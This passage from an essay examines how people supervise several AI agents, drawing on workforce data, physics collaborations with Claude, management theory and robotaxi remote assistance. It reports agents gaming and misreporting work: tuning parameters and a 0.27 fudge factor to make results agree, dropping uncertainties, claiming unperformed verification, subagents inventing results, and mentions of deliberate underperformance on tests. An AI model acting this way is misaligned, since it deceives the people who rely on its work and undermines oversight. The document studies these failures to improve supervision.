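The interviews are more useful for showing how people reach their limit. Developers typically started a second session while waiting for the first, and this waiting is what the robot researchers meant by free time. One developer with five or six sessions was almost always answering or redirecting an agent. Others failed to notice that an agent had stalled, or lost track of which session was working on what.

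An experiment with the ParallelPilot dashboard suggests how much better tools can help. Developers using it completed short programming tasks at a 63% higher rate and had on average one more agent running at the busiest moment, although they did not feel significantly more in control.

This pattern fits Olsen and Wood's division of interaction time. A dashboard can help with the first two parts by showing which agent needs attention and what it was doing. The developer still has to understand the problem, which probably takes most of the time when the agent has written something complicated. The tasks were short, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gain would last through a full day.

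Reading speed further limits how many agents one person can supervise. *ParallelPilot* cites measurements in which coding agents wrote between 33.9 and 46.8 tokens a second, a token being about three quarters of a word. An average adult reads about 5.3. An agent that wrote continuously for half an hour would produce between three and four and a half hours of reading. Agents spend part of their time waiting for programs to run, so the real ratio is lower, but a person could still hardly read everything that even one agent writes, and anyone who runs several leaves most of their output unread.

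### What Anthropic measured

The most detailed figures from a large workforce come from *How Employment is Changing at Anthropic*, which the Anthropic Institute published in October 2026. It reports that agents worked six hours for each hour their users worked. It draws on internal records, surveys and interviews with 17 employees. Two of its four authors are economists at Anthropic, and the others work at MIT and the software company Atlassian, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*.

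Financial Express reports that the ratio was 19 to one in the company's research organisations. Someone who only reviewed could spend five minutes on each half hour of agent work at a ratio of six to one, and about a minute and a half at 19 to one.

The ratio does not mean that each person supervises six agents, because it compares agents' running time with people's working hours. According to Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales*, the researchers assumed that people work 40 hours a week and added up the running time of all agents, including subagents, which are agents that another agent starts. One request that starts ten subagents for an hour therefore adds at least ten hours to the total. The researchers left out waits of more than 30 minutes, which suggests that shorter waits may count as work.

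The study also found that interactive sessions, in which an employee directs the agent, spent about 80% of their time waiting for human input. Financial Express describes this as a bottleneck of human attention, and one engineer spoke of "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention". But the figure depends heavily on whether idle nights count. If an agent works for four hours and then waits in an open session for 16 hours because its user has gone home, it has also spent 80% of the time waiting, but this is not evidence that the user was overloaded.

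Diario TI mentions the 30-minute rule only for the comparison of hours, so it is unclear whether the researchers also applied it to the 80%. If they did, the 80% would exclude nights and consist of short delays during the working day, which would be much stronger evidence that employees cannot keep up.

The 15 agents that wait for review also spend 80% of their time idle, but this is a coincidence. A single agent that works for half an hour and then waits two hours for an answer would also be idle 80% of the time. Waiting is not necessarily a problem, because an idle agent costs little and doesn't add to the pile of unread results.

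The estimates of reading time are more direct evidence of a shortage of attention. Reading all the output of interactive sessions would take an engineering or research employee 424 hours a week. Someone who read for 40 hours a week would get through about 9% of it, less than the 15% in the example. The estimate was 43 hours for finance and accounting and 35 for sales. Much of this text probably does not need reading, so the estimates indicate how selective employees have to be but don't measure how many mistakes they miss.

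Employees have responded by using agents to help manage other agents. The share of interactive sessions devoted to this work rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. It includes writing instructions, building systems to track agents and coordinating several of them. In terms of the formula, this work can shorten every later interaction or add overhead that grows with the number of agents. The rise is compatible with both, and because it is a share of sessions, it does not measure how much of an employee's day the work takes.

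The median employee also spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, and technical staff without management duties spent 16% more. Six hours of review a day therefore looks optimistic for these employees.

### More output, and fewer beginners to check it

Anthropic's engineers each produced about 5.1 times as many commits in May 2026 as in December 2025. The researchers found no significant difference between AI-written and human-written code in how often someone later deleted it, removed it because of a bug or reversed the change. One might have expected quality to fall if the engineers could read only a small part of the new code.

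This is only partly reassuring, because each of these measures depends on somebody noticing a fault, so code with an undiscovered defect counts as good. The researchers acknowledge that their indicators miss some aspects of quality. They also compared 192 engineers who adopted coding agents with 74 who did not, and found that output rose sharply among the adopters. However, the engineers chose whether to adopt, and those with ambitious projects had more reason to do so.

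Evidence from outside Anthropic suggests that much of the extra code does not become finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied more than 500,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Diario TI reports that, in the September 2026 version of their working paper, successive generations of AI tools raised commits by a cumulative 240%, the number of projects by 80% and releases by only 30%. On those figures, developers make about two and a half times as many commits per release as before.

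A shortage of human review would produce this pattern, since someone has to decide that software is ready before releasing it. The pattern could also arise because developers save their work in smaller pieces when they use an agent, or start more projects that they never meant to publish. The study compares matched groups of developers and is not a randomised experiment. It also covers all kinds of AI coding tools, so it cannot isolate the effect of supervising several agents at once.

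An organisation that produces more than its staff can check could hire more reviewers. Anthropic has kept hiring technical staff, but junior employees fell from 27% of new technical hires at the start of 2025 to 9% by 2026, and their share of the technical departments fell from 21% to 14%. About a third of managers overseeing machine-learning staff and a fifth of those overseeing software engineers said they were hiring less because of AI.

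The managers' answers are evidence that AI is one cause of the change, but the shares alone do not prove it. Because the company tripled in size within a year, the shares also do not show whether the number of junior hires fell, or by how much. Managers now look more for judgement and autonomy and less for expertise in a particular field. That makes sense if the main task is to direct agents and decide which results to trust.

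People without technical training are also supervising agents that write code. The study found two coding sessions a month among Anthropic's non-technical employees in August 2025 and 90 in May 2026. One sales representative built a custom dashboard and a sales-tracking system in three to four hours. A longer review adds little for someone who cannot read code, so they have to judge the result by whether it appears to work.

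## Supervising agents as a professor supervises students

A professor usually understands a doctoral student's work, unlike someone who supervises code they can't read, but has no time to repeat a calculation that took the student a year. Universities deal with this problem through mentoring, and people who work with AI agents often compare them to students. OpenAI, for example, describes one of its systems as a "research intern".

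### How mentoring controls quality

Supervisors exert much of their control by choosing the problem. Ergosphere's *The machines are fine. I'm worried about us* (2026), an essay by an astrophysicist, describes a hypothetical new assistant professor with two doctoral students. The professor gives each student a problem similar to ones that other people have solved. The professor could finish either problem in a month or two, but expects a beginner to need a year. The students start by reproducing a known result, so their early mistakes show up as differences from that result.

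The professor then meets each student every week and asks simple questions, such as whether the student has checked the units and printed the intermediate results, and what the answer should look like. Students who have to explain their work usually reveal what they do not understand. Over the year, the professor learns where each student tends to make mistakes and can check those places first.

Students get more freedom as they build a record of sound work. Matthew Schwartz, a theoretical physicist at Harvard, describes the stages in *Vibe physics* (2026). First-year students mostly take classes. Second-year students get well-defined projects, often follow-ups to earlier studies, which he can easily check. From the third year they work on open-ended problems, choose their own direction and sometimes realise that the original question was wrong. By then the professor can read less of their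 work, because their record is evidence that the unchecked parts are sound too.

### A second-year project for an agent

In December 2025 Schwartz gave Claude Opus 4.5 a second-year project. When electrons and positrons collide at high energy, they produce a spray of particles, and a number called the C-parameter describes its shape. It is 0 when the particles fly out in two opposite directions and 1 when they spread out evenly. With three particles it can be at most 3/4, so a higher value needs a fourth. At 3/4 the usual method of adding successive corrections fails, because some of the corrections grow without limit. Resummation fixes this by adding up the terms that cause the problem from all the corrections together.

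The resulting paper, *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory* (2026), extends a method that Schwartz and colleagues had already applied to two similar quantities. Schwartz was confident he could do the calculation himself.

Under the rules he set, he could give Claude only text prompts, and could not edit its files or paste in his own calculations. He could pass on work by OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini if he had obtained it through text prompts too.

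A single prompt asking for the whole paper failed with every leading model. Schwartz therefore had the three models draft plans and merge them, which produced 102 tasks in seven stages. Claude worked through the stages in about two and a half hours and wrote up each task in a file so that it could look up earlier results. It still needed watching, since it announced that it was ready for the second stage after seven of the 14 tasks in the first.

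By the end of the third day, Claude had written a 20-page draft. The equations seemed right and the plots looked as expected until Schwartz read the draft closely.

### What Schwartz caught, and how

Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots agree instead of looking for the cause of the disagreement. Schwartz noticed a logarithm of 3 that seemed wrong, and when he pressed, Claude acknowledged that it had masked the problem. A later plot showed the prediction with a neat uncertainty band. The standard method combines three sources of uncertainty, but Claude had dropped one because it seemed too large, and had then altered the curve to make it smoother.

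The most serious error was in the factorisation formula, which splits the calculation into parts that physicists can work out separately. Every later result depended on this formula. Claude had copied something from a different physical system without adapting it, and the formula looked so natural that Schwartz missed the error at first. He needed hours to confirm it, but then took only two sentences to tell Claude which part was wrong and that it had to derive a new one from first principles. Claude did so.

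Other claims in the draft had no derivation. One was that soft radiation (low-energy particles) raises C in proportion to its energy. When Schwartz asked Claude to start from scratch, Claude found that the effect depends on the square of the particles' sideways momentum. The final paper uses this relation to explain why the predicted distribution drops abruptly at 3/4, so the draft had contradicted one of the main results. Claude also wrote "verification" documents with coefficients that appeared nowhere in the paper.

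Schwartz found more errors through checks that are standard in his field. For example, a prediction must not depend on the arbitrary scales that physicists introduce in the calculation, and in the right limit it must reproduce simpler known results. Claude did not know which checks to run. Once Schwartz named one, Claude finished it in about five minutes, whereas a student new to it might take two weeks.

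He also had GPT and Gemini check the calculations. The models caught some of each other's errors, and GPT solved an integral that Claude had got wrong. But in a few cases all three missed the same terms, including a leftover log(4π) that a standard procedure should have removed.

A careful reader without this training would have caught the skipped tasks and perhaps the altered curve. To find the wrong formula, Schwartz had to know how this problem differed from the one Claude had copied from.

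Schwartz reports that the project took 270 sessions, 110 drafts and 50 to 60 hours of his time over two weeks. He estimates that it would have taken him three to five months alone, or one to two years with a student. Claude wrote about 8.6 million tokens, which would take an average adult about 450 hours to read, so Schwartz must have left most of the raw output unread even though he set out to check every step. His account is a guest post on Anthropic's website. He says other physicists are using the paper, but the main evidence that it is correct is his own checking.

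### Fifteen problems in a cosmology program

The cosmologist Nhat-Minh Nguyen kept a more systematic record of a similar collaboration. In *Physics Is All You Need?* (Nguyen, 2026), he describes 57 sessions over 12 working days in which Claude Code built a program that predicts how galaxies cluster.

Nguyen could compare the results with those of an established program that does the same calculation. Each test was written before the code it checked. Every new session could read in a shared log what earlier ones had tried. A written rule banned "fudge factors", numbers tuned only to make a test pass.

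Nguyen lists 15 supervision events. The agent resolved ten of the problems alone, mostly errors in conventions or in copying formulas, because a failed test showed it where to look. In two more, Nguyen sped up the work by noticing that a result had the wrong overall size, which comparisons of shape did not reveal. The tests did not catch the other three, which needed his judgement. In each, the agent treated a reduction in the error as proof that it had found the cause.

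One of these took up 33 of the 57 sessions. The agent had designed the code as if a certain blurring of the galaxy pattern were the same in every direction, but the blurring depends on the angle to the observer's line of sight because the galaxies' own motions affect it. No choice of coefficients could correct for that, so each adjustment improved one result and made another worse, and errors ranged from 8% to 86%. Nguyen told the agent in general terms to reconsider its design, but it went on adjusting the coefficients. When he named the missing physical effect, it rebuilt the code in a single session and the errors fell to about 2% or less.

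Two results still failed narrowly. The agent tried multiplying one term by different values between 0 and 1, and found that 0.27 brought every result within 1% of the established program. Nguyen asked what this number meant in the theory, or whether it came from the established program. It had no basis in either. Setting the number to zero raised errors above 1% again, so it had been compensating for a fault elsewhere. The real correction took three lines and needed no tuned number. The agent had not recognised 0.27 as a fudge factor because it treated the number as a free parameter in an existing formula.

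Nguyen concludes that the supervision rules mattered more than the model's ability, but he varied neither. He also recommends testing with several sets of cosmological parameters, but such tests were already in use and missed 0.27. Only a question from someone who knew the theory exposed it. The counts are also approximate, since Nguyen considers any total from 13 to 15 defensible and relied partly on memory to decide who had solved what. The events he labels as autonomous include the one in which the agent introduced 0.27.

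### Open-ended research without a mentor

Both physicists supervised the work closely. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an agent has an advanced student's freedom but no meetings with a supervisor. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers on AI, which the agents could not have found online. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's data have changed. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and a separate budget for computing. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

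The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faults in rented computers and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for more readable text. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The authors thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own, but the agents discarded them after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried and rejected six approaches within 14 hours, decided that no solution existed, and spent most of the remaining time documenting the failure.

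Each agent also had an AI reviewer, which never accepted a draft and raised many of the faults that the human authors later found. Both agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than starting again. Something similar happened when Nguyen gave his agent a general warning. Nobody in this experiment gave the agents a specific hint like the one that rescued his project, so the results do not show whether a mentor could have saved these papers.

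Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same failures. Two papers are still a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach. The agents also had to deliver a paper and could not report failure instead. Some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, and they disclose this as a possible bias. The team plans to test newer models.

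### Where agents differ from students

A student usually remembers a correction, but an agent keeps one only if someone writes it down where the agent will read it. 4 gravitons' *What AI Physicists Are Missing and What They Aren’t*, a post on a physics blog, points out that by default each new session loses whatever earlier ones solved. Agents do not always follow written corrections either. Schwartz had Claude record its conventions, but it kept going back to the textbook versions. A physicist in Rutgers' *When Your Research Partner Is Actually Artificial Intelligence* also likened Claude to a graduate student, but had to supervise it carefully because it sometimes repeated the same errors.

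However, a written correction can reach a whole fleet of agents, as when Sumner changed a workflow, and it can carry over to new work. *Agentic AI for QCD perturbation theory* (Lundstrum, 2026) reports that once an agent had completed one particle physics calculation, its instructions transferred very well to similar calculations, which then took hours and little effort.

A polished draft is weaker evidence of understanding when it comes from an agent than when it comes from a student. A beginner normally needs months to write a complete draft and has to understand much of the subject along the way. Schwartz remarks that no student would have handed him a full paper after three days and called it perfect.

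A professor also has to question an agent differently from a student. Claude told Schwartz that it had verified results when it had not, and under pressure it tended to give the answer he seemed to want, so asking whether it was sure helped little. Narrow questions worked better. Nguyen's agent correctly answered that 0.27 appeared nowhere in the established program, and a request for a full derivation exposed the false claim about soft radiation.

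One student's record is a poor guide to how the next will perform. Copies of the same model with the same instructions are much more alike, so one copy's record should be a better guide to another's performance, although none of these studies measured how much better. Such a record applies only to a particular model and kind of task. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, the same agents were excellent at engineering and poor at research. Models also change quickly. *galpy with differentiable, accelerated backends* (2026) describes a five-month project in which an astronomer used successive versions of Claude, so part of the record he built up was about models he no longer used.

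Copies of the same model will probably make similar mistakes. Even models from different companies missed the same terms in Schwartz's calculation. But the overlap is only partial. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a subagent had invented or misrepresented results, and the orchestrator, which had been told to double-check, caught all five.

An agent also has no reputation to lose, whereas a student who fakes a plot risks a career. Schwartz wanted to name Claude as a co-author, but the preprint server's rules forbid it because a language model cannot take responsibility, and he accepted the point. He adds that students often put their names to papers they do not fully understand, and that everyone blames the professor for errors. So the professor is responsible in both cases, but cannot rely on fear of the consequences to keep an agent honest. Agents are not necessarily less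 honest than students, though, because ambition tempts students to exaggerate. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested gave up their more marketable claims when the evidence went against them, and the researchers found no sign that the final papers hid or misrepresented experiments.

### When agents get more freedom

A student earns freedom through a record of good judgement. Supervisors have instead given agents a great deal of freedom mainly when an expert could check the result independently.

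Spider's Web's *Noblista użył Claude’a do fizyki. Tak powstał nowy dowód* (2026) reports that Claude, working largely on its own, proved a relation for the physicists Giorgio Parisi and Francesco Zamponi. Numerical calculations had already confirmed the relation very precisely, so the two knew what the proof had to show. They still found inaccuracies in it, which Claude corrected. Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) reports that the physicist Andrew Strominger chose a problem he could state clearly. An OpenAI model worked on the proof for 12 hours, and then he and his colleagues spent a week taking the solution apart and checking it by hand.

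Claude had even less guidance when staff at Anthropic took up a challenge from Matt von Hippel, the physicist who writes 4 gravitons. According to *Some HEP-TH News*, they gave Claude a very long particle-physics calculation and did little more than tell it to keep going. The result went to Lance Dixon, a specialist who already had techniques to validate it. These experts all needed a reliable way to test the finished work, but not weekly meetings.

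### One expert and one line of work

These cases pair one expert, or a few, with one line of work, so they do not show that mentoring scales to many agents. Nguyen sometimes ran several sessions in parallel, but these sessions investigated possible causes of the same bug. Schwartz spent 50 to 60 hours over two weeks, or 25 to 30 hours a week, so he could not have supervised two such projects in a full-time week. Finding out why agents failed can take even longer. Kirgis's team spent more than a hundred hours on the logs, according to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*.

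Schwartz has since tried to run more projects at once. By March 2026 he typically had four or five going and moved between windows to check results and send new prompts, though he says most of his attempts at ambitious problems fail. In October, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Great At Science But Not At Being A Scientist*, he reported 36 manuscripts in 18 fields over three months, on subjects ranging from the life histories of forest trees to word stress in more than 6,000 languages.

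At 50 to 60 hours each, 36 manuscripts would take about 2,000 hours to supervise, while three months of full-time work is roughly 500. Better models, a toolkit Schwartz built for exact calculations, and help from specialists in other fields may explain some of the difference. But Schwartz also admits that he can judge Claude's claims in his own field and tends to just agree with them elsewhere. An ecologist had to tell him that one technically correct finding would probably interest nobody, and then helped turn it into a better model.

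A professor with students in 18 fields would have the same difficulty, and universities avoid it by assigning students to professors who know their subject. The number of agents one mentor can supervise therefore depends on how many of their tasks the mentor understands and how much time each one takes.

Schwartz has partly moved away from the comparison with students and now looks for problems that suit Claude's broad knowledge and speed. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *If Claude Can Do The Technical Work, What Should Scientists Learn?* (2026), Anthropic summarized his argument that working with a language model as with a human collaborator is not currently the best way to use its scientific strengths.

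### The student as the purpose of supervision

The Ergosphere essay objects that the comparison misunderstands the purpose of supervision. In its example, two imaginary students, Alice and Bob, each publish a sound paper. Alice spends her year reading papers, getting stuck and working out why. Bob has an agent summarise the papers, repair his code and write his text. Only Alice can now do research without help, so if the project was meant to train a scientist, Bob's failed.

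The argument depends on the field. Its author says that nobody's life depends on the exact age of the universe, so astrophysics matters mainly for the people it trains, whereas a cure for Alzheimer's would be valuable whoever found it. Also, most people who supervise agents at work want the product, so they are more like the developers of Bun than like this professor.

According to the essay, Schwartz caught Claude's errors because he had done similar calculations by hand for decades. If Bob had supervised Claude instead, the paper would have been wrong and nobody involved would have known. This problem extends well beyond astrophysics. If agents take over the work through which people learn to supervise, fewer people will eventually be able to supervise agents. The author argues that a better model would not solve this because it would only widen the range of problems that need an expert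 supervisor.

On 4 gravitons, von Hippel considers the objection that since computers took over long calculations, physics students have done well without working out strings of digits by hand, as Leonhard Euler did in the 18th century. He answers that programming a calculation still teaches people to be exact about what they mean, because they can predict what each instruction will do. Prompting an agent requires the same precision but teaches it badly, because the results are unpredictable. He also doubts a second objection, that AI will eventually do science without supervisors, partly because scientists rarely write down how they think, but he says he has no decisive argument against it.

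In the Harvard Gazette's *I don’t know if this is going to turn out well* (2026), Michael Brenner, a Harvard professor who also works with Google, reaches the opposite conclusion to the essay's. He thinks universities need more graduate students, since each should achieve more with AI. This assumes that students still learn their subject while an agent does much of the work, which the essay disputes. Neither Brenner nor the essay offers data.

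A stronger reply is that universities can separate training from production. Schwartz estimates that working with a student makes a paper take one to two years instead of three to five months, so professors have always accepted slower research to train people. With an agent that finishes in two weeks, training a student means giving up more time, but a professor can still use agents for some projects and give others to students to work through themselves.

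The essay gives a good reason to doubt that they will. Departments and hiring committees count papers, and Alice and Bob have one each. But the essay also assumes that a year of weekly meetings would reveal no difference between them, which is plausible only if the professor asks about progress and never asks Bob to derive a result at the blackboard.

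## Managers, remote operators and senior clinicians as models

Many managers supervise people whose work they could not do themselves, so they cannot rely on probing questions the way a professor can. A finance director, for example, may depend on payroll software without being able to read its code. Remote operators of driverless cars and senior doctors usually understand the work they supervise, but each covers several cars or patients at once.

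### Managers and employees

The usual advice to managers, which goes back to Peter Drucker, is to set goals and limits, leave the employee to do the work, and assess the result afterwards (summarised in Baum, Kiener and colleagues, *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, 2026). Economists study the same arrangement in principal-agent theory, where a principal (here the manager) gives a task to an agent (here the employee) who knows more about how the work is going and may want different things.

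A manager sees the result of an employee's work but not the effort behind it, a problem economists call hidden action. Sales may fall because a salesperson was lazy or because customers had less money. Employers often respond with an incentive such as a commission, which gives employees a reason to work hard when nobody is watching. Contracts are also incomplete, because nobody can write down in advance what an employee should do in every situation.

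Incentives can backfire. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that rewarding what is measured can draw effort away from what is not. Suppose a support worker will work eight hours a day for a fixed wage and splits them between answering customers and writing guides that prevent future questions. The employer can count the answers but cannot measure the quality of the guides, so it offers a bonus of b for each hour's worth of answers:

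pay = fixed wage + b × hours spent answering

If both tasks are equally tiring, a worker who moves an hour from the guides to the answers gets no more tired and earns an extra b. Any bonus above zero therefore leads the worker to stop working on the guides. An employer who needs both tasks done should pay no bonus, even though it can measure one of them perfectly. Holmström and Milgrom also suggested putting the measurable tasks in one job, with strong incentives, and the others in a separate job with a fixed wage.

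### What remains without a wage or a career

An AI agent has no wage or career that a supervisor could use as an incentive. Baum and colleagues think that the vocabulary of principal-agent theory applies to AI agents but that its assumption of competing interests does not. They replace that assumption with misalignment and drift, meaning that an agent may have dispositions that differ from what its principal asked for. Tomašev and colleagues likewise say that most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, though they cite controlled experiments in which models deliberately underperformed on tests.

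Hidden action is still a problem, though a milder one. An agent's trace records far more than most managers ever learn about an employee's day, so the supervisor could usually find out what happened, but the trace is too long to read.

Holmström and Milgrom's result also applies well to agents that earn no wage. It fits the empty functions that Sumner's agents used to make code compile and the value of 0.27 that Nguyen's agent used to reduce an error. The developer's training rewards and the supervisor's tests replace the bonus, and the agent puts its effort into whatever they check. A supervisor cannot switch to a fixed wage but can hide some of the tests from the agent. Separating the jobs also works, for example by giving a second agent only the task of rejecting bad workarounds.

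Incomplete contracts are a bigger problem with agents than with people. Employees fill the gaps in their instructions with what they have picked up from colleagues, and a manager can check their understanding in conversation. Baum and colleagues argue that neither is reliable with an agent, so the principal has to write down the plans and values that an employee would absorb. In their example, an agent that handles a research-group leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour, needs explicit rules on whom to turn down, what is confidential and when to ask. This may overstate the difference, since a language model has learned much about ordinary professional conduct from its training text. That text would cover the norm that unpublished results are usually confidential, but not the fact that this group has already shared its results with a particular journalist.

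Employees also object to bad instructions. Fisher and Touzani, a management professor and the head of an AI company, warn in *Weary managers of the world, get ready to learn a new skill* (2025) that an AI will not push back on a bad goal or say when it has made up a fact. That is too strong as a general rule, because Claude Code often stops to ask for clarification. Still, it is safer for a manager to take an experienced employee's silence as agreement than an agent's.

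### Subordinate, teammate or expert

In *Your AI agent can be a teammate*, a Fortune commentary from August, Ferrazzi and Smith (2026) argue that people treat an agent as a tool, an intern, a service provider, a teammate or an expert. People who treat it as an intern may waste time correcting work it already does well. Those who treat it as a service provider may lose sight of how the work gets done, those who treat it as a teammate may assume it shares the team's knowledge and responsibility, and those who treat it as an expert may not question it at all.

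Ferrazzi and Smith's most useful point is that one agent can need several of these roles. It might analyse a large dataset as an expert and then need supervising like an intern on an unfamiliar task. The five roles are plausible but not an established finding, because Ferrazzi and Smith give no sample or method for the research behind them. Their firm also coaches companies in working with AI.

"Teammate" is a particularly loose term, even among researchers. *Same Team Label, Different Evidence* (2026) audited studies of human-AI teams and found that similar-looking papers covered quite different things, including advice, oversight and coordination between peers. Only 20 of 86 papers specified who could see the AI's output. A finding about "teams" may therefore have little bearing on a person who has to check an agent's work.

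### Whether the label changes how people check

Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, tested the effect of labels. They surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, 23% of whom worked in organisations that list AI agents on their organisational or workflow charts. In the experiment, 813 managers had 20 minutes to review up to five job descriptions or budget documents with planted errors. Everyone received the same documents, but one group read that they themselves had used an AI tool to draft them, another that "ALEX-3", an AI employee, had drafted them, and a third that Alex, a human employee, had drafted them.

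Across all the managers, the label made no statistically significant difference to any main outcome. It did matter among those whose organisations already had AI agents on their charts:

| Managers with AI agents on the chart | "AI tool" | "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Review accuracy (0 to 1) | 0.44 | about 0.37 |
| Asked for another review | 50% | about 72% |
| Responsibility assigned to themselves | 51% | about 42% |
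| Responsibility assigned to the AI | 19% | about 27% |

The accuracy score combines the share of errors a manager found with the share of flagged passages that were errors. It fell by 16%, but did not fall comparably when the draft came from a human employee. In HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles explains that managers tend to assume their organisation would not have given them a bad AI employee, and then pass the checking on to someone else.

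The experiment paid managers for requesting another review when they had found fewer than half of the errors and penalised them for requesting one when they had found more. Managers who checked less well therefore had good reason to ask, so the rise in requests is not entirely a bad sign. In a real company, though, the second reviewer may see the same label and check no better.

The result is suggestive but far from settled. If 23% of the 813 also had agents on their charts, the result rests on roughly 190 managers, or about 60 per label. Organisations choose whether to list agents, and those that do are more often large or in technology and finance. Wiles and colleagues found that industry, company size and the managers' own use of AI did not explain the pattern. The wording also differed in more than the job title, since managers had "recently started using" the AI tool, whereas ALEX-3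 had been on the team for six months. Longer acquaintance alone probably does not explain the drop, because the human Alex had also been there for six months.

Popular accounts have made the finding sound more general than it is. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), which summarises a Harvard Business Review article by members of the same team, reports 18% fewer errors found but does not mention the subgroup. Ferrazzi and Smith repeat the figure, also without mentioning the subgroup. Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, does report that the differences in the full sample were insignificant.

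An organisation that wants to give its agents job titles can reduce the risk with little effort. Wiles and colleagues suggest naming a person responsible for each agent's work and setting review standards so that asking for a second opinion does not replace a careful first reading.

### Remote operators and driverless cars

As of 17 February 2026, the driverless taxi company Waymo had a fleet of 3,000 cars and about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any given time, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about 43 cars per assistant, far more than the handful of agents that most developers run.

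Assistants can cover so many cars because they do not watch them. The engineer Thomas Sheridan divided a supervisor's work into planning a task, teaching the machine, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the result. Baum and colleagues point out that monitoring is the hardest of these to do well for long. Waymo leaves monitoring to the car's software, which sends a question to whichever assistant is free when it encounters something ambiguous, such as a blocked lane. The assistant suggests a path or confirms what the car has detected, usually within seconds, and is then free to help another car. In a February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey, Waymo writes that the car keeps driving while it waits, can reject the advice, and resolves the vast majority of its questions before anyone answers.

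The vehicle also has to be safe if nobody answers. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, has made this an explicit requirement (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). If no assistant responds, the truck carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway, so a slow answer delays the truck but should not cause a crash.

Waymo's ratio does not show how often its cars need help. A post that Human Progress reproduced cites the ratio as evidence that the cars handle the vast majority of situations without human input, but the ratio is also compatible with cars that ask for help constantly. The fleet drives about four million miles a week, or roughly 340 miles for every hour that an assistant is on duty. At an assumed average of 15 miles an hour, that would be about 23 moving cars per assistant. If each answer took ten seconds, one assistant could help each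 of those cars about once every four minutes.

Knowing how often remote assistants receive requests would settle this. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, says that all seven companies the senator asked refused to disclose it. Waymo does publish crash figures, and it reports that its cars have had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers in the same areas. Those figures measure the whole system, so they do not show how often the assistants were needed or wrong.

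Remote assistants sometimes make mistakes. Senator Markey's office cites a federal investigation into an incident in which a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after an assistant gave the car incorrect information. The companies had assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice.

### When every car asks at once

On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and the traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars can treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a human assistant a request to confirm this. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that requests arrived faster than the assistants could answer them.

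More than 1,500 cars stalled at junctions or in traffic, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and at least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless cars, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

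A high ratio of cars to assistants works only if few cars need help at the same time. If 1,500 cars send a request at once and 70 assistants spend a minute on each, the last car waits about 21 minutes. On an ordinary day, the same requests would be spread over many hours without a noticeable queue. Stopping was also less safe than usual, because a car that stops in a traffic lane holds up the cars behind it. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, which is hard to resolve if assistants handle each car separately.

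AI agents can easily fail together in this way. If a shared database goes down or an instruction turns out to be ambiguous, every agent in a fleet may stop with the same question. A supervisor can sometimes answer all of them with one correction, which was not possible for 1,500 cars in different streets. Another remedy comes from the driverless-car company Zoox, which tracks how busy its assistants are and makes fewer cars available when they are overloaded. Similarly, a supervisor of agents could start no new tasks while finished ones are piling up.

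The bigger difference is that a car's software can often detect when it is uncertain about a junction and ask for help, while an agent that has misunderstood its task, like the one that took the fruit-fly shortcut, may not be uncertain at all. A supervisor who only answers requests will never hear about such errors.

Better displays can help with the problems that show up. Adomaitis, a researcher at the Swedish institute RISE, compares supervising agents with real-time strategy games, in which a player directs many units at once. His colleague Sverker Janson may have seven agent terminals open, and none of them shows how the agents' work fits together. A strategy game can show the whole map and let the player zoom in on a unit in trouble because the program tracks the exact state of every unit. Nobody has a comparable measure of whether an agent's legal analysis is going well, so a dashboard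 may indicate that all is well when the agent's argument is bad.

Adomaitis also describes a team of agents that spent two weeks building a large piece of software almost without human help. When every intermediate result had to be perfect, the agents got stuck in loops. They made progress only once they could continue with imperfect code and repair it later. This is a reason not to stop agents for every small fault, but he does not report how many faults remained at the end.

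### Senior clinicians and several operating rooms

In many American hospitals, one anaesthesiologist supervises the anaesthesia for several operations at once. A nurse anaesthetist or a doctor in training stays with each patient, and the anaesthesiologist moves between rooms and comes when called. Unlike a remote car assistant, the anaesthesiologist can take over completely.

Burns and colleagues (2022), in *Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality*, studied how patients fare as each anesthesiologist covers more operating rooms at once. They used the records of adults who had major inpatient surgery, other than heart surgery, at 23 US hospitals between 2010 and 2017. After matching similar operations with different staffing, they had 578,815 patients to compare. The outcome was death within 30 days or any of six kinds of major complication,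 including heart problems, bleeding and infection.

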